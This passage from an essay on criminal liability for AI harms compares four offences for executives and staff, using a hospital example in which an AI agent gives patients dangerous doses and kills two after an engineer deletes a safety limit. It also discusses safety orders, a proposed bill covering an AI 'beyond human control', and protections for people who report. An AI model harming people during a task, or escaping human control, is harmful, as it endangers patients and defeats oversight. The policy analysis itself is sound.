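*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum post written after the Hugging Face break-in, goes further than either of them by proposing that anyone who deploys an AI be criminally liable for what it does, however careful they were. One reader replied that a man whose dog bites someone should pay the medical bills, but not be treated as if he had bitten the person himself. Another saw an advantage in the proposal because companies would gain nothing by avoiding evidence of danger if ignorance were no defence. Slabe's offence keeps most of that advantage without convicting a company that did everything right.

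Slabe and Diamantis still have to answer Tsetis's complaint that companies treat fines as a cost. Suppose a developer would earn $300 million by releasing a model two months early, and expects a 10% chance of a $1 billion fine. The expected fine is $100 million, so releasing early is still profitable. At the same 10% chance, the fine would have to exceed $3 billion to make the early release unprofitable.

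Slabe responds that a criminal court can also withdraw a model or supervise the company's safety programme. Withdrawal costs a company most when the model is most valuable, so it is harder to treat as a routine expense. But withdrawal would also hurt hospitals and other customers that depended on the model and had done nothing wrong.

A company might also protect its money by putting its riskiest product in a subsidiary with few assets, but that would not protect an executive who personally decided to release it. Company liability is therefore the better response to an accident that nobody at the company foresaw, while personal liability is more useful when somebody knew about the danger and released the product anyway.

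### Four offences in the hospital example

Legislators who want to punish individuals could choose among at least four offences, which would convict different people in the hospital example.

| Offence | Chief executive who read the memo | Chief executive who saw a green tick | Safety lead who advised delay | Engineer who deleted the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying to a regulator | Only if she hid the dangerous doses | No | Only if they joined in the lie | Only if they joined in the lie |
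| Defying a safety order | Only if she ignored an order | Only if she ignored an order | No | Probably not |
| Reckless release | Probably | Probably not | No | Only if they knew of the danger and helped the release |
| Officer liability without knowledge | Yes, if the company broke a safety rule | Probably, if the company broke a safety rule | No, because they could not stop the release | Probably not |

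A law against lying about test results would push developers to report them accurately, and would delay honest companies very little. But a company that runs no tests has no results to misreport, so legislators would also have to make testing compulsory. Like certification, the law would not stop an executive who told the truth about the agent's dangers and released it anyway.

A safety order closes that gap if the regulator acts on the report. Anthropic has drafted a bill that would require an outside evaluator to report an imminent danger to the US Commerce Department within 72 hours. A federal judge would then decide whether to halt the release. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, the bill would cover only dangers that could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a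 biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI beyond human control, so the bill would not help patients on the pumps. An executive who defied the judge could already go to prison for criminal contempt of court.

Making it a crime to defy the regulator's orders would push developers to obey quickly, and to argue about safety with the regulator rather than a jury. It would also give them a reason to hide bad news from the regulator, which makes it more important to punish concealment too.

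The offence of reckless release best matches what most people would find blameworthy. The British law firm Mishcon de Reya has asked whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that causes cyber harm should be a crime. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the superintelligence bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would apply its 20-year maximum sentence to certain company decision-makers who recklessly break the law.

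If it were a crime to knowingly take an unjustified risk, an executive who knew of a fault would have a strong reason to fix it or delay the release. Executives would also have a reason to avoid learning about faults. Jurors would have to decide whether the benefits justified the risk, so the lack of a settled standard would be a bigger problem for this offence than for others. The offence would work best when the company's own tests had found the danger and someone chose not to use an available safeguard.

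Officer liability without knowledge is the only one of the four that would convict the chief executive with the green tick for the release itself. Ignorance would not protect her, so she would have a strong reason to make sure bad results reached her. She might also delay useful products or give someone else formal power over releases. The chairman in South Korea's Sampyo case was acquitted partly because the company had a separate chief executive. Since this offence can convict someone who did not know of any problem, a fine or a ban from running an AI company seems fairer than prison, unless the person was seriously negligent.

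For most developers, the first two offences would improve safety the most with the least delay. An offence of reckless release is worth adding to cover executives who tell the regulator the truth but then take an indefensible risk before the regulator can respond.

### Protecting people who report problems or object

Any of these offences could make people more secretive, so legislators should consider protecting those who promptly report a danger. They could, for example, bar prosecutors from using the report as evidence against the person who made it, while still letting them use the original test results and emails. The company would then lose less by reporting, and no one could make existing evidence of a crime unusable by reporting it.

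Legal protection for people who report incidents should apply only if they report quickly, and it should not cover lies or a decision to leave a dangerous system running. OpenAI would not have qualified for the June break-in involving the Medicare website, because the Australian government did not hear about it until September. The Australian review recommended exploring protections for people who report incidents and near misses. Piper Alderman notes that the government's announcement did not mention limits on how officials could use the information in those reports.

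In the hospital example, a company that reported the first death within a day and switched off the agent would have saved the second patient, and it should receive a lighter penalty for that. The chief executive should still be held liable for the first death if she had read the memo. Otherwise, she could take the original risk knowing that a quick report would excuse her.

Staff who object need a different kind of protection. The law could give a defence to anyone who explained the danger to someone with the power to stop the release and did nothing afterwards to hide the danger or bring it about. The safety lead would qualify, but the engineer would not if they objected and then deleted the limit anyway, though a judge could consider the objection when sentencing them.

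A defence like this could lead employees to object in writing to every release, just to protect themselves in case something went wrong. Requiring them to name a specific danger and give a reason would help. The safety lead could cite the 3 dangerous doses in 2,000 simulated cases, but an employee who wrote only that the agent "may pose risks" should not be protected.
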